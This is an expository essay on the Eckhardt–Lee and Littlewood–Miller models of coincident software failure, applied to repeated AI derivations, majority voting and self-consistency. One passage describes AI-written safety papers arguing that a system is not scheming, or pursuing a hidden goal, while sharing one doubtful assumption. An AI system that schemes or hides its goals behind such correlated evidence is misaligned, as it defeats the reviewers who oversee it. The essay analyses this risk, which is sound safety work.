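# The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models of coincident failure, applied to AI research on hard questions

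## Why derive a result more than once?

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models are probability models from software engineering that describe how often separately written programs fail on the same input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA technical memorandum, set out the first, and Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989. Both models rest on the observation that some inputs are harder than others. Many programmers make mistakes on a hard input, even if they have never met, so their programs tend to fail on it together.

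The original concern was software for flight control and reactor protection, where a second program can compensate if the first fails. But the mathematics applies to any task that several parties attempt separately. In AI research, a person may ask an AI system to derive a result, ask again, perhaps ask a different system as well, and take agreement among the answers as a sign that the result is correct. The more often the derivations go wrong together, the weaker that evidence is. On hard questions, it can be much weaker than the systems' average error rates suggest.

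### Worn parts and design faults

Engineers have long protected machines with spares. Pumps and relays wear out independently, so if one of two identical pumps breaks this week, the other will probably keep working until someone repairs the first. According to Eckhardt and Lee, hardware designers assume that components have no design faults in common and that separate processes of physical decay cause most failures. Under those assumptions, an identical spare is as good as a different one.

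A design fault is present in every copy of a program, and the same conditions trigger it in each one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that has failed once will fail whenever exactly the same circumstances return, until someone removes the fault. Running copies can still help. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software in loose step, and Littlewood and colleagues cite records in which this arrangement survived 82% of the failures caused by software, because many faults show up only in a particular state of the machine. But when the input alone is enough to trigger the fault, both copies fail.

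That happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other stood by to take over. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software failed while converting a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity that was too large for it to handle. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, which is sensible if the cause is a random hardware failure and a healthy backup is waiting. In the timeline that Universität Bielefeld hosts, the backup stopped first and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, although nothing in either unit had worn out. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

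If copies have the same faults, the natural remedy is to have somebody else write the second program. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this in the late 1970s under the name *N-version programming*. N teams write programs from the same requirements without talking to one another, a computer runs all the programs on each input, and a voting rule picks the output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, pointed out that the method relies on independently developed programs also failing independently. Their experiment found evidence against this assumption.

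Airbus used differently written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, and several railways did the same in their signalling. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, keeping the versions separate would have restricted the conversations between software engineers and system engineers that help guard against mistakes in the requirements.

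### The pair, the vote and the product rule

Two arrangements of versions are enough for most purposes. The simpler is a *pair*, which fails only if both versions fail. For example, a nuclear plant might have two protection computers, each with its own sensors and program, and each able to shut down the reactor on its own. The system misses a dangerous condition only when both programs miss it.

The other arrangement is a *majority vote* among three or more versions, usually an odd number. The IEC, which sets international standards for electrical technology, requires at least three versions in its definition of N-version programming and counts the whole unit as failed if there is no majority. The choice between a pair and a vote depends largely on what can happen after a disagreement. A reactor can shut down and lose some output, but an aircraft in flight still needs a rudder setting, so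 a third version breaks the tie.

How reliable are these arrangements? The *product rule* gives a tempting answer. If versions A and B fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, and their failures are statistically independent, then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B.

If their failures are independent, two versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs fail together once in a million. A vote among three versions with the same failure probability p fails if exactly two or all three fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 1/1,000, this is just under three in a million. The vote fails more often than the pair because the joint failure of any of three pairs makes it fail. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, also finds a factor of up to three when comparing the chances that a pair and a trio of programs contain too many faulty members.

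Much of the product rule's appeal is that it would save testing. To be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers must run it on about 4,600 demands without a failure. For once in 10,000, they need about 46,000, and Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England. Once in a million would take about 4.6 million. With the product rule, a team could test two programs on 4,600 demands each and multiply the two failure rates to get once in a million.

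Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the programs fail independently. Without that assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 could have a joint failure rate anywhere from zero, if they never fail on the same input, to one in 1,000, if they always fail together and the second program adds no reliability. One in a million is just one value in that range. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the assessor has to measure the reliability of the two-version system itself, which brings back the testing that the product rule was supposed to avoid.

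### From programs to research questions

The vocabulary carries over to research with small changes. "Version" can mean any separately produced attempt, whether a program or a derivation.

| In software | In research |
|---|---|
| A program written to a specification | A *run*: one sample from an AI system on a question, with no sight of other runs |
| An input, or demand | A *question* |
| The usage distribution, or demand profile: how often each kind of input arises | The *question profile*: how often each kind of question arises |
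| A wrong output | A wrong result |
| The voter | Whoever compares the answers |

A team writes a program once, and the same program is then used on every input, whereas each run of an AI system addresses a single question. Because the system usually chooses its words partly at random, a second run may succeed where the first failed. Asking one system twice is therefore closer to commissioning two programs from graduates of the same school than to installing two identical units in a rocket.

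The probability that two randomly chosen versions both fail on a randomly chosen question is the same whether someone draws the versions once and keeps them or draws new ones for each question. However, an unusually bad pair of programs stays bad for as long as it is in use, while an unusually bad pair of runs affects only one question.

The question profile matters because a failure rate depends on the questions as well as the system. Littlewood and colleagues stress that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers cannot predict its reliability under one pattern of use by testing it under another. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of routine lemmas wrong and 60% of open problems. If one question in ten is an open problem, its overall error rate is 7.8%. If half are, the same system's rate is 31%. People rarely ask five systems to confirm a routine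 lemma, so the questions that get repeated derivations are likely to be harder than those used to calculate a published average.

A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same question, whether or not their wrong answers match. Eckhardt and Lee count failures this way because a flight computer with no correct majority can't do its job in either case. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, wanted to count only similar errors. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that if producing no result is acceptable, any program can be made perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

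Joseph's distinction matters more in research than it did in avionics. A reader who sees two different wrong answers can tell that something is wrong and can stop to investigate, but two identical wrong answers look just like a confirmation. So alongside the rate of coincident failure, research needs the *matching rate* s, the probability that two wrong runs on the same question give the same wrong answer.

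### Three meanings of "independent"

Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate way" in which writers on this subject use the word "independent". The word covers at least three properties, and much of the trouble arises when people achieve one and then claim another.

The everyday meaning of independence is *no communication*. Two teams work at different universities, or two runs take place in separate sessions, and neither sees the other's output. This meaning describes how people or machines produced the versions, and an organiser can arrange and check it. Separated teams can still receive the same mistake. If one team finds a fault in the shared specification, the project managers may send a correction to every team, and a mistake in that correction would reach all the programs.

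Versions fail with *independence given the question* if, for a fixed question x, knowing that one version failed does not change the probability that another did. The *difficulty* of x, written θ(x), is the probability that a version drawn at random from some population fails on x. If independence given the question holds, two versions from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Littlewood and colleagues regard this independence as a strong condition, one that supporters of diverse software might see as an unreachable ideal.

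Independence between runs on a given question is much easier to achieve when the runs come from a single AI system. Two samples from the same fixed model, given the same prompt and fresh random numbers, are separate draws. A misconception learned from the training data makes θ(x) high on the questions it affects, but it creates no further link between the runs once the question is fixed. Similarly, two tosses of a bent coin that lands tails nine times in ten are independent, even though both will usually come up tails.

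The product rule requires *failure independence*, which means that on a question drawn at random from the question profile, the chance that both versions fail equals the product of their overall failure rates. Knight and Leveson insist that this is a statistical property and that only a statistical test can establish it. They contrast it with Avizienis's conjecture that separate programming efforts would make similar errors improbable, which nobody could test because he never quantified it. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failure independence does not follow from the other two properties. Even if the versions come from teams that never spoke and fail independently on every question, the product rule can still give the wrong answer.

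### Cheap runs and scarce reviewers

Cost used to confine N-version programming to a few industries. Producing N versions of a program costs around N times as much as producing one, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, but language models have sharply reduced that cost. Knight and Leveson needed 27 students at two universities to get 27 programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used the same specification with 69 combinations of AI coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of these produced programs that passed an entry test of 200 cases. Repeating a derivation takes even less organising, because someone only has to submit the question again.

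Reviewers' time, however, is still scarce. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect AI agents to produce more research than people do, and faster, which puts human reviewers under pressure to read quickly and makes them more likely to miss mistakes. A researcher without time to check a forty-page argument can instead have AI agents derive the result four more times and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Avizienis had a similar hope for software in 1984, that developers might both cut costs and improve reliability by combining versions that had not gone through verification testing.

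Bowkis and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in safety research. Ten AI-written papers each give evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If readers treat the papers as independent evidence, the risk looks low. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption about how such systems behave, the risk is much higher than it looks, even though each paper may be sound within its stated uncertainty.

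Suppose an AI system is wrong on one question in ten, and a researcher has it derive the same result three times. If the runs fail independently, all three will be wrong on one question in 1,000, and a busy researcher could reasonably skip reading the derivations. If the system instead always fails on the same tenth of the questions, all three runs will be wrong on one question in ten, which is no better than a single run. The average error rate is one in ten in both cases, so it can't show which one applies.

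## Why do independently built versions fail together?

Eckhardt and Lee modeled how errors are spread over the questions and used the model to calculate how often two versions fail together. The derivation uses two random draws and one line of algebra.

### A random version and a random question

Start with one finished program. Eckhardt and Lee describe it by a *score function* v(x), which equals 1 if the program gives a wrong output on input x and 0 if the output is right. For counting failures, nothing else about the program matters. If Q(x) is the probability that input x arises in use, the program's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

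failure rate of this program = Σ Q(x) v(x).

Nobody knows a program's score function in advance, because it depends on which mistakes the programmers happen to make. So the model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a project might have produced. Littlewood and colleagues admit that this is unusual, since a company that commissions a program gets only one. Eckhardt and Lee allow the population to be either a real group of programmers or the imagined results of repeating the same project many times. Salako and Strigini (2013) write in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that a random draw is still the right description of a program that already exists, as long as nobody knows on which inputs it fails. The idea is less strange for an AI system, because each run really is a random sample.

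If the version is random, so is its score on x. The score is either 1 or 0, so its mean is the probability that it is 1. This mean is the difficulty θ(x), which Eckhardt and Lee called the "intensity of coincident errors" before the name "difficulty" came into use.

The second draw picks the question, with probabilities given by the question profile. Averaging the difficulty over the profile gives

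E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x),

which is the chance that a random version fails on a random question. This is the ordinary average error rate that a benchmark would report if its questions matched the profile.

### Squaring before averaging

Now draw two versions separately from the same population and give them both question x. Each fails with probability θ(x). Given the question, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The question is random too, so the last step is to average over the profile:

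P(both fail) = E[θ²] = Σ Q(x) θ(x)².

The product rule does these operations in the other order. It averages the difficulty first and then squares the average, which gives (E[θ])². The two results differ by the variance of the difficulty, Var(θ), which is the average squared distance between a question's difficulty and the mean:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

A variance can't be negative. So two versions from one population will, on average, fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts, and the more the difficulty varies, the larger the gap. Here are three ways to arrive at an average error rate of 10%:

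| Difficulty of the questions | One version fails | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% on one question in five, 0% on the rest | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 100% on one question in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 100% |

If an AI system returns the same answer to a question every time, θ(x) can only be 0 or 1. Then θ² equals θ, and a second run adds nothing, whatever the average error rate.

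### What the versions may have in common

The derivation assumes that the two versions are drawn separately, which Salako and Strigini call the independent sampling assumption. They point out that it allows a good deal of similarity. If two teams have the same blind spots, θ(x) is high on the inputs those blind spots affect, but the formula still holds.

The independence assumption fails if a chance event during the work affects both versions. Suppose a project manager sends both teams the same clarification about input x. Half the time it is correct, and each team's program fails on x with probability 0.1. Half the time it is misleading, and that probability is 0.5. The difficulty of x is the average, 0.3, so if the failures were independent, both programs would fail with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Because the teams share the clarification, the probability is actually (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13.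 The extra 0.04 is again a variance, here the variance of the failure probability on a single input across the project's possible histories.

Salako and Strigini treat an influence as part of the fixed conditions once its value is known. By the same reasoning, a misleading sentence in a prompt that every run receives is part of what makes the question difficult, and the formula needs no correction. This reasoning does not apply when one run has read another's answer, because the second run's result then depends on the first's.

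### Rare errors can still coincide

The product rule holds only when the variance of θ(x) is zero. Eckhardt and Lee prove that, for any number of versions, failures are independent if and only if θ(x) is the same for every input x that can arise. They add that anyone who multiplies average failure rates is implicitly assuming that all inputs are equally difficult, because replacing θ(x) with its average turns their formula into the product rule.

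They illustrate the theorem with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another condition with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin on its own lands tails half the time, so the product rule gives 0.25 for two tails. The true probability is

½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26.

The coins don't affect each other. They share only the condition under which someone tosses them, just as two programs share an input. The gap is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together.

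Eckhardt and Lee say explicitly that low difficulty does not imply independence, so even systems good enough to make errors rare on every question can fail together more often than chance predicts. In one of their hypothetical populations, no program ever fails on about 98.98% of inputs. On the remaining inputs the difficulty runs from 1% to 10%, so nine programs in ten handle even the worst input correctly. The average failure rate is about two in 10,000. Their figures imply that two programs from this population fail together about six times in a million, while the product rule predicts about four times in a hundred million, which is too low by a factor of roughly 145.

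*Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) uses data from about 3,000 first attempts at a fairly simple problem from an online archive. These real programs were much worse, with between 10% and 23% of them failing on any given input, but the failure rates were fairly even across inputs. The highest rate, or difficulty, was k = 2.25 times the lowest. Bishop and Strigini show that the joint failure rate is then at most (k + 1)²/(4k) times the product rule's figure. That is about 1.17 times, so the joint rate can be no more than 17% above the rule's figure, whichever inputs people use most.

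Good programs are still preferable, since a pair from the archive would fail together on at least one input in a hundred, which is far worse than six in a million. But the product rule, though nearly right for the bad programs, is badly wrong for the good ones. Bishop and Strigini call the troublesome kind of difficulty function "spiky". A good system is quite likely to have one if its makers have removed almost all errors from the easy questions and left some on the hard ones.

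### Five inputs and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, with five possible inputs and four programs that a team might write. The percentages at the top of the table are the probabilities of the inputs.

| Program | Chance that a team writes it | x₁ (99%) | x₂ (0.1%) | x₃ (0.4%) | x₄ (0.45%) | x₅ (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 10% | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
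| π₂ | 20% | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| π₃ | 40% | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| π₄ | 30% | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Difficulty θ | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of an input is the total chance of the programs that fail on it. For x₃ these are π₂ and π₃, which gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Weighting each difficulty by the probability of its input gives the average failure rate:

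E[θ] = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058.

For two programs, square the difficulties first:

E[θ²] = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037.

The product rule would put the probability that both programs fail at 0.0058², or 0.0000336. The true probability is 0.0037, which is 110 times as large, and about 99% of it comes from the variance term. If the first program fails, the probability that the second also fails is 0.0037/0.0058, or about 64%.

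The second program cuts the failure rate by a bit more than a third, from 0.58% to 0.37%. If the product rule held, it would cut the rate by a factor of 172.

Because so many of their failures happen together, the two programs disagree less often than an independent pair would. In the same example, exactly one program is wrong on 0.42% of inputs. If the programs had the same individual failure rates but failed independently, that figure would be 1.15%. Someone who counts disagreements could easily mistake the lower figure for a sign of quality.

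### One failure as evidence

One program's failure can raise the chance that another fails, even if neither affects the other, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. Before any program has failed, there is a 0.85% chance that the input is x₃ or x₄, the two hardest in the example. Once one has failed, that chance is 96%, so the second program is probably running on an input on which most programs fail.

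In general, dividing the joint failure rate by the single failure rate gives

P(second fails | first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

The first term is the probability of failure someone would expect without knowing that the first version failed, and the second is how much that knowledge raises it. If difficulty doesn't vary, knowing about the first failure doesn't change the estimate, so the second term is zero.

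*The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) applies the same reasoning beyond software, to a nuclear reactor with two separate sets of protective hardware. In some emergencies, more pieces of equipment have to work, so the hardware is more likely to fail. If one set has failed, the emergency was probably a demanding one, so the other set is more likely to have failed as well.

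This applies even when a researcher knows exactly which question they asked, because they usually don't know how difficult it is for the AI system. If they knew that the system fails on this question 30% of the time, they would put the next run's chance of failure at 30% whether or not the last run failed. Without that figure, they may be unable to tell whether the system nearly always gets the question right or nearly always gets it wrong. A failure should then raise their estimate of θ(x), and with it the chance that the next run fails. The average in the formula is over the questions that the researcher can't tell apart.

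A program's failure on one input is also evidence about the program itself. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, note that the choice of input and the choice of program play exactly dual roles in the model, so one can swap them. If a randomly chosen program fails on one input, it is probably one of the worse programs, so it is more likely to fail on a second, separately chosen input. In the five-input example, the chance that it fails on both is 0.0000465, compared with 0.0000336 if the failures were independent. This effect is much weaker than the tendency of two programs to fail on the same input, because the programs differ in quality far less than the inputs differ in difficulty.

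### Difficulty for whom?

The difficulty θ(x) depends on who is answering as well as on the question. Littlewood and colleagues stress that the probability of each program being written reflects how people develop programs, so changing the process changes the difficulties. Suppose that, in their example, better training leads teams to write π₄ whenever they would have written π₃. The difficulty of x₄ then drops from 0.7 to 0.3 and that of x₅ rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so a different input is now the hardest, even though the inputs themselves haven't changed.

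For an AI system, the population depends on the model, the prompt, the tools and the time allowed for reasoning. For a current system, θ may be low on a theorem that took mathematicians decades and high on a puzzle that a child can do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies difficulty functions to generative models that write and check software. It argues that a model that writes code and a model that checks it may share the learned assumptions that determine what is difficult.

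This dependence made θ very hard to measure. Estimating the difficulty of a single input requires running many independently written programs on it, and a real project has two or three. Bishop and Strigini call the estimation normally impossible for real projects, and the measurements they could cite came from toy problems. Hardware failure rates were easier to estimate. For the reactor that Bishop and colleagues studied, engineers had identified fewer than 20 types of emergency and estimated how often the equipment would fail in each, but they could estimate only one overall failure rate for the software. With AI systems, repeated sampling has made θ much easier to estimate, at least on questions whose answers are known.

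Partial knowledge can still be useful. Since θ(x)² is never more than θ(x) times the highest difficulty of any question, Bishop and Strigini can use a known limit:

P(both fail) ≤ highest difficulty × E[θ].

In the five-input example, the limit is 0.7 × 0.0058, or about 0.0041, which is close to the true 0.0037. An engineer could calculate this limit from only the average failure rate and the difficulty of the hardest input. However, if there is even one possible question on which every version fails, the highest difficulty is 1, and the limit equals the failure rate of a single version.

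### The average pair and a particular pair

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, name another limitation besides the unknown difficulties: the model predicts only averages. The joint failure rate of 0.37% in the five-input example is an average over all the pairs of programs that two teams might write. The actual pairs look like this:

| Programs that the two teams write | Chance | Both fail on |
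|---|---|---|
| π₄ and one of the others | 42% | no inputs |
| Each team writes π₂ or π₃ | 36% | 0.85% of inputs |
| π₁ and either π₂ or π₃ | 12% | 0.45% of inputs |
| π₄ twice | 9% | 0.05% of inputs |
| π₁ twice | 1% | 0.55% of inputs |

None of these pairs has a joint failure rate of 0.37%. In 42% of cases the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. In 46% of cases the teams either write the same program or write π₂ and π₃, which behave identically. Both programs then fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second adds no protection. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, therefore warns that little can be said in advance about a specific pair.

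A pair that never fails together is no evidence against the theorem. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to a coin that lands heads twice in two tosses, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. Such a pair can even come from a population with constant difficulty. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely programs and ten equally likely inputs, and each program fails on a different input. Every input then has a difficulty of 0.1. Two different programs never fail together, but one time in ten both teams write the same program, and that pair fails together on a tenth of the inputs. The average joint failure rate is therefore 0.01, as the product rule gives, although no pair fails independently.

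If we add an eleventh input, as likely as the others, that all ten programs handle correctly, difficulty is no longer constant, and the average pair fails together slightly more often than the product rule predicts (0.0091 against 0.0083). Nine pairs in ten still never fail together. Bishop and Strigini make the general point that the average can show positive dependence even if most pairs show none or show negative dependence. A few pairs that fail together much more often than the product rule predicts can raise the average enough to cause this.

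The calculation for a specific pair of programs does not use the difficulties. Littlewood and colleagues show that the pair's joint failure rate is the product of the two programs' own failure rates plus the covariance of their score functions, which is positive if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) addresses how to predict this rate for a given pair, which the owner of a safety system has to know. For repeated runs of an AI system, the average over pairs is more useful. If a researcher runs a system twice on each of several hundred questions, the differences between pairs average out, and the share of questions on which both runs are wrong will be close to E[θ²].

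## Does adding more versions and taking a vote help?

Adding a second version can't make a system less reliable if the system fails only when both versions fail, but a majority vote can become less reliable as versions are added. Two wrong versions outvote one correct version, and on a question that most versions get wrong, the added votes are mostly wrong too.

### The majority-vote formula

Suppose an odd number of versions, N, vote on a question with difficulty θ. Because they fail independently given the question, counting the wrong versions is like counting tails in N tosses of a bent coin. The vote fails if at least m = (N + 1)/2 versions are wrong, which has probability

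h(θ; N) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = N.

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k versions are wrong. As with the pair, averaging over the question profile comes last:

P(vote fails) = E[h(θ; N)] = Σ Q(x) h(θ(x); N).

Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which counts wrong answers against the vote even if they all differ, gives these failure probabilities:

| Difficulty θ | 1 version | 3 versions | 5 versions | 21 versions |
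|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.12% | 0.008% | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99.9% |

The AI system in the earlier example gets 2% of routine lemmas and 60% of open problems wrong, or 7.8% of all questions if one in ten is an open problem. A vote among three runs is wrong on 6.6% of questions, among five on 6.8%, and among 21 on 8.3%, which is worse than a single run. Putting the average rate of 7.8% straight into h would give only 0.4% for five runs. Voting increases mistakes on the open problems even though it removes nearly all the mistakes on lemmas.

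### Why one half is the dividing line

Suppose five versions have voted and two more join them. The newcomers can change the result only if the first vote was as close as possible. If three of the five were wrong, two correct newcomers rescue the vote. If two of the five were wrong, two wrong newcomers spoil it. The probabilities are

P(rescue) = 10θ³(1 − θ)⁴ and P(spoil) = 10θ⁴(1 − θ)³.

Dividing the second by the first gives θ/(1 − θ), which is more than 1 exactly when θ is more than one half. For any odd N, the net change in the failure probability is

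h(θ; N + 2) − h(θ; N) = C(N, m) [θ(1 − θ)]ᵐ (2θ − 1).

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) starts from the same identity, written for successes. The identity's last factor doesn't depend on N, so on any one question extra votes either always help or always hurt. The power of θ(1 − θ) shrinks fastest when θ is far from one half. On those questions, accuracy changes little after the first few votes, so later changes come mostly from questions with θ near one half. Liu also shows that if a fair coin settles ties, going from an odd number of versions to the next even number doesn't help, so four versions do exactly as well as three.

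As N grows, h tends to 0 for questions with difficulty below one half and to 1 for those above it. The failure rate of a very large vote is therefore the share of questions with difficulty above one half, plus half the share with difficulty exactly one half. In the example, that is 10%.

Smaller votes can fail less often than this limit, but no vote is more reliable than a single version on questions with difficulty above one half. In the example, failures on these questions alone make up at least 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, of all questions, regardless of the number of runs.

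A similar floor appears in a model of pools of different language models by Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They give each model a score on each question, made up of a part common to all the models and a private part, and the model errs if its score is too low. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' scores and ε is each model's error rate, the error of an ever larger pool tends to

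Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with ρ = 0.5, this is about 12%. It is also the share of questions on which the common part pushes the error rate above one half, so it is the same limit as before, with a particular shape assumed for the difficulties. Turkmen and colleagues prove it for the best possible rule for combining the answers, so weighting the votes more cleverly would not help.

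*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a related model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In that model too, some error remains even in large committees. The fitted model can help decide how many votes a committee should require to accept a claim when false acceptances and false rejections are not equally harmful.

### When a vote beats one version

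In the table, voting among five versions lowers the failure rate by about 8 percentage points at a difficulty of 0.4 and raises it by the same amount at 0.6. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the gain and loss match in this way for any two difficulties equally far from one half.

This gives them a sufficient condition for a vote to do at least as well, on average, as a single version. Each band of difficulties above one half must be no more probable than its mirror image below one half. For instance, questions with difficulties between 0.6 and 0.7 must come up no more often than those between 0.3 and 0.4. A profile with no question above one half always meets the condition. Liu proves that under the same condition the failure rate never rises as more versions vote, and that each added pair of versions helps no more than the previous pair.

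The condition is not necessary for voting to help. The example with one open problem in ten does not meet it, because no problems at 0.4 offset the open problems at 0.6, but a vote of three runs still does better than one run.

An average failure rate below one half does not guarantee that voting helps. If half the questions are lemmas and half are open problems, a single run is wrong on 31% of them, a majority vote of three runs on 32%, and a vote of five on 34%. Voting can lower the failure rate by at most two percentage points on the lemmas, where a single run rarely fails, but can raise it by up to forty on the open problems.

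Liu constructs five question profiles on which a single run is wrong exactly 25% of the time. Putting them into the formula gives very different results:

| Difficulty of the questions | 1 run | 5 runs | 21 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a quarter, 0 on the rest | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.75 on a third, 0 on the rest | 25% | 29.9% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 on 5/24, 0.4 on 5/24, 0 on the rest | 25% | 26.2% | 24.4% | 20.8% |
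| 0.6 on 30%, 0.1 on 70% | 25% | 21.1% | 24.8% | 30% |
| 0.49 on 25/49, 0 on the rest | 25% | 24.6% | 23.6% | 0% |

Extrapolating from a few votes is therefore risky. After five runs, voting appears to hurt in the third profile and help in the fourth, but both trends reverse with more runs. In the last profile, voting eventually removes every error, but 21 runs remove very few.

"One version" in these comparisons means a version picked at random. A vote can be more accurate than a random version but less accurate than the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 different models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

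### The 1985 examples

Nobody had measured a difficulty distribution in 1985, so Eckhardt and Lee assumed several to see what the formula would give. Their main example is the population described earlier, with an average failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a difficulty of at most 10%. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the vote's failure rate below 10⁻⁹, the kind of very strict target they had in mind for critical systems. With the assumed difficulties, it takes 17 versions. A vote among five fails about 2.3 times in a million, roughly 27,000 times as often as it would if failures were independent.

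They then tried populations with a much lower average failure rate. In one, the hardest inputs had a difficulty of 5%, and nine versions met the target. In another, the average failure rate was only 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, but some inputs had a difficulty of 15%, and meeting the target took 21 versions. The main example needed four fewer versions, even though its average failure rate was about 37 times as high. In a large vote, the hardest inputs cause most of the remaining failures, even if they are very rare.

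In all these populations the difficulty stays well below one half, so a vote among enough versions will meet any target failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee next moved a little of the probability to difficulties above one half. With one such distribution, the failure rate could never fall below 5 × 10⁻⁶, however many versions voted. With another, the failure rate fell as versions were added, up to seven, and then rose, although even a very large vote remained better than a single version.

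Their most extreme case has a difficulty of 0.6 on a small set of inputs and zero everywhere else. Every added version makes the system worse, and its failure rate climbs towards five thirds of a single version's. They called this case "perhaps highly unlikely", which is reasonable for flight software that has been through testing but less so for research, where people may well ask a system questions that it gets wrong more often than not.

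### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the members vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. People still cite this *jury theorem* to defend majority decisions.

In the terms of the Eckhardt–Lee model, the theorem needs independence given the question and a difficulty below one half on that same question. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that we can't justify both conditions together, and that both are easy to believe because the argument for each is about a different kind of trial. Judges are usually right, so each judge is more likely than not to be right on a trial picked at random. Their votes are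 independent on one particular trial, because once the trial and its evidence are fixed, nothing else connects them.

If the trial is fixed, the competence premise is doubtful. Dietrich imagines an innocent defendant who confesses in court to protect the real murderer. Most judges will get that trial wrong, however good they are in general, and adding judges makes a wrongful conviction more likely. If the trial is random, competence is plausible but independence fails, because each wrong vote is a sign that the evidence is misleading, which makes other wrong votes more likely.

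An observer can't easily tell which kind of trial it is. If the evidence points strongly towards guilt, the observer can predict that nearly every judge will vote to convict, so the judges will be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. To know which, the observer would have to know whether the defendant did it. Similarly, if a researcher gets the same yes-or-no answer from 20 runs, the agreement suggests that θ is close to 0 or close to 1, but doesn't show which.

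Dietrich concludes that the independence premise is the one to give up, at least where the problem varies. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) likewise find a "fundamental tension" between the two premises and criticise the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. Eckhardt and Lee's formula avoids the conflict by assuming independence only once the question is fixed and letting competence vary between questions. As a result, a large jury is right only on the questions that most of its members would get right.

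### Polling language models

Asking a language model the same question several times and taking the most common answer is a standard technique called *self-consistency*. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested it with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on physics, science and fact-checking questions. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls per question from 2 to 1,000. When they separated the questions by difficulty, accuracy kept rising on the easy ones and falling on the hard ones.

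They also worked out the best number of votes for a simple two-option case. Suppose a share α of the questions has difficulty θ₁, below one half, and the rest has difficulty θ₂, above it. Then the best N is the odd number closest to

2 log[α(1 − 2θ₁) / ((1 − α)(2θ₂ − 1))] / log[θ₂(1 − θ₂) / (θ₁(1 − θ₁))].

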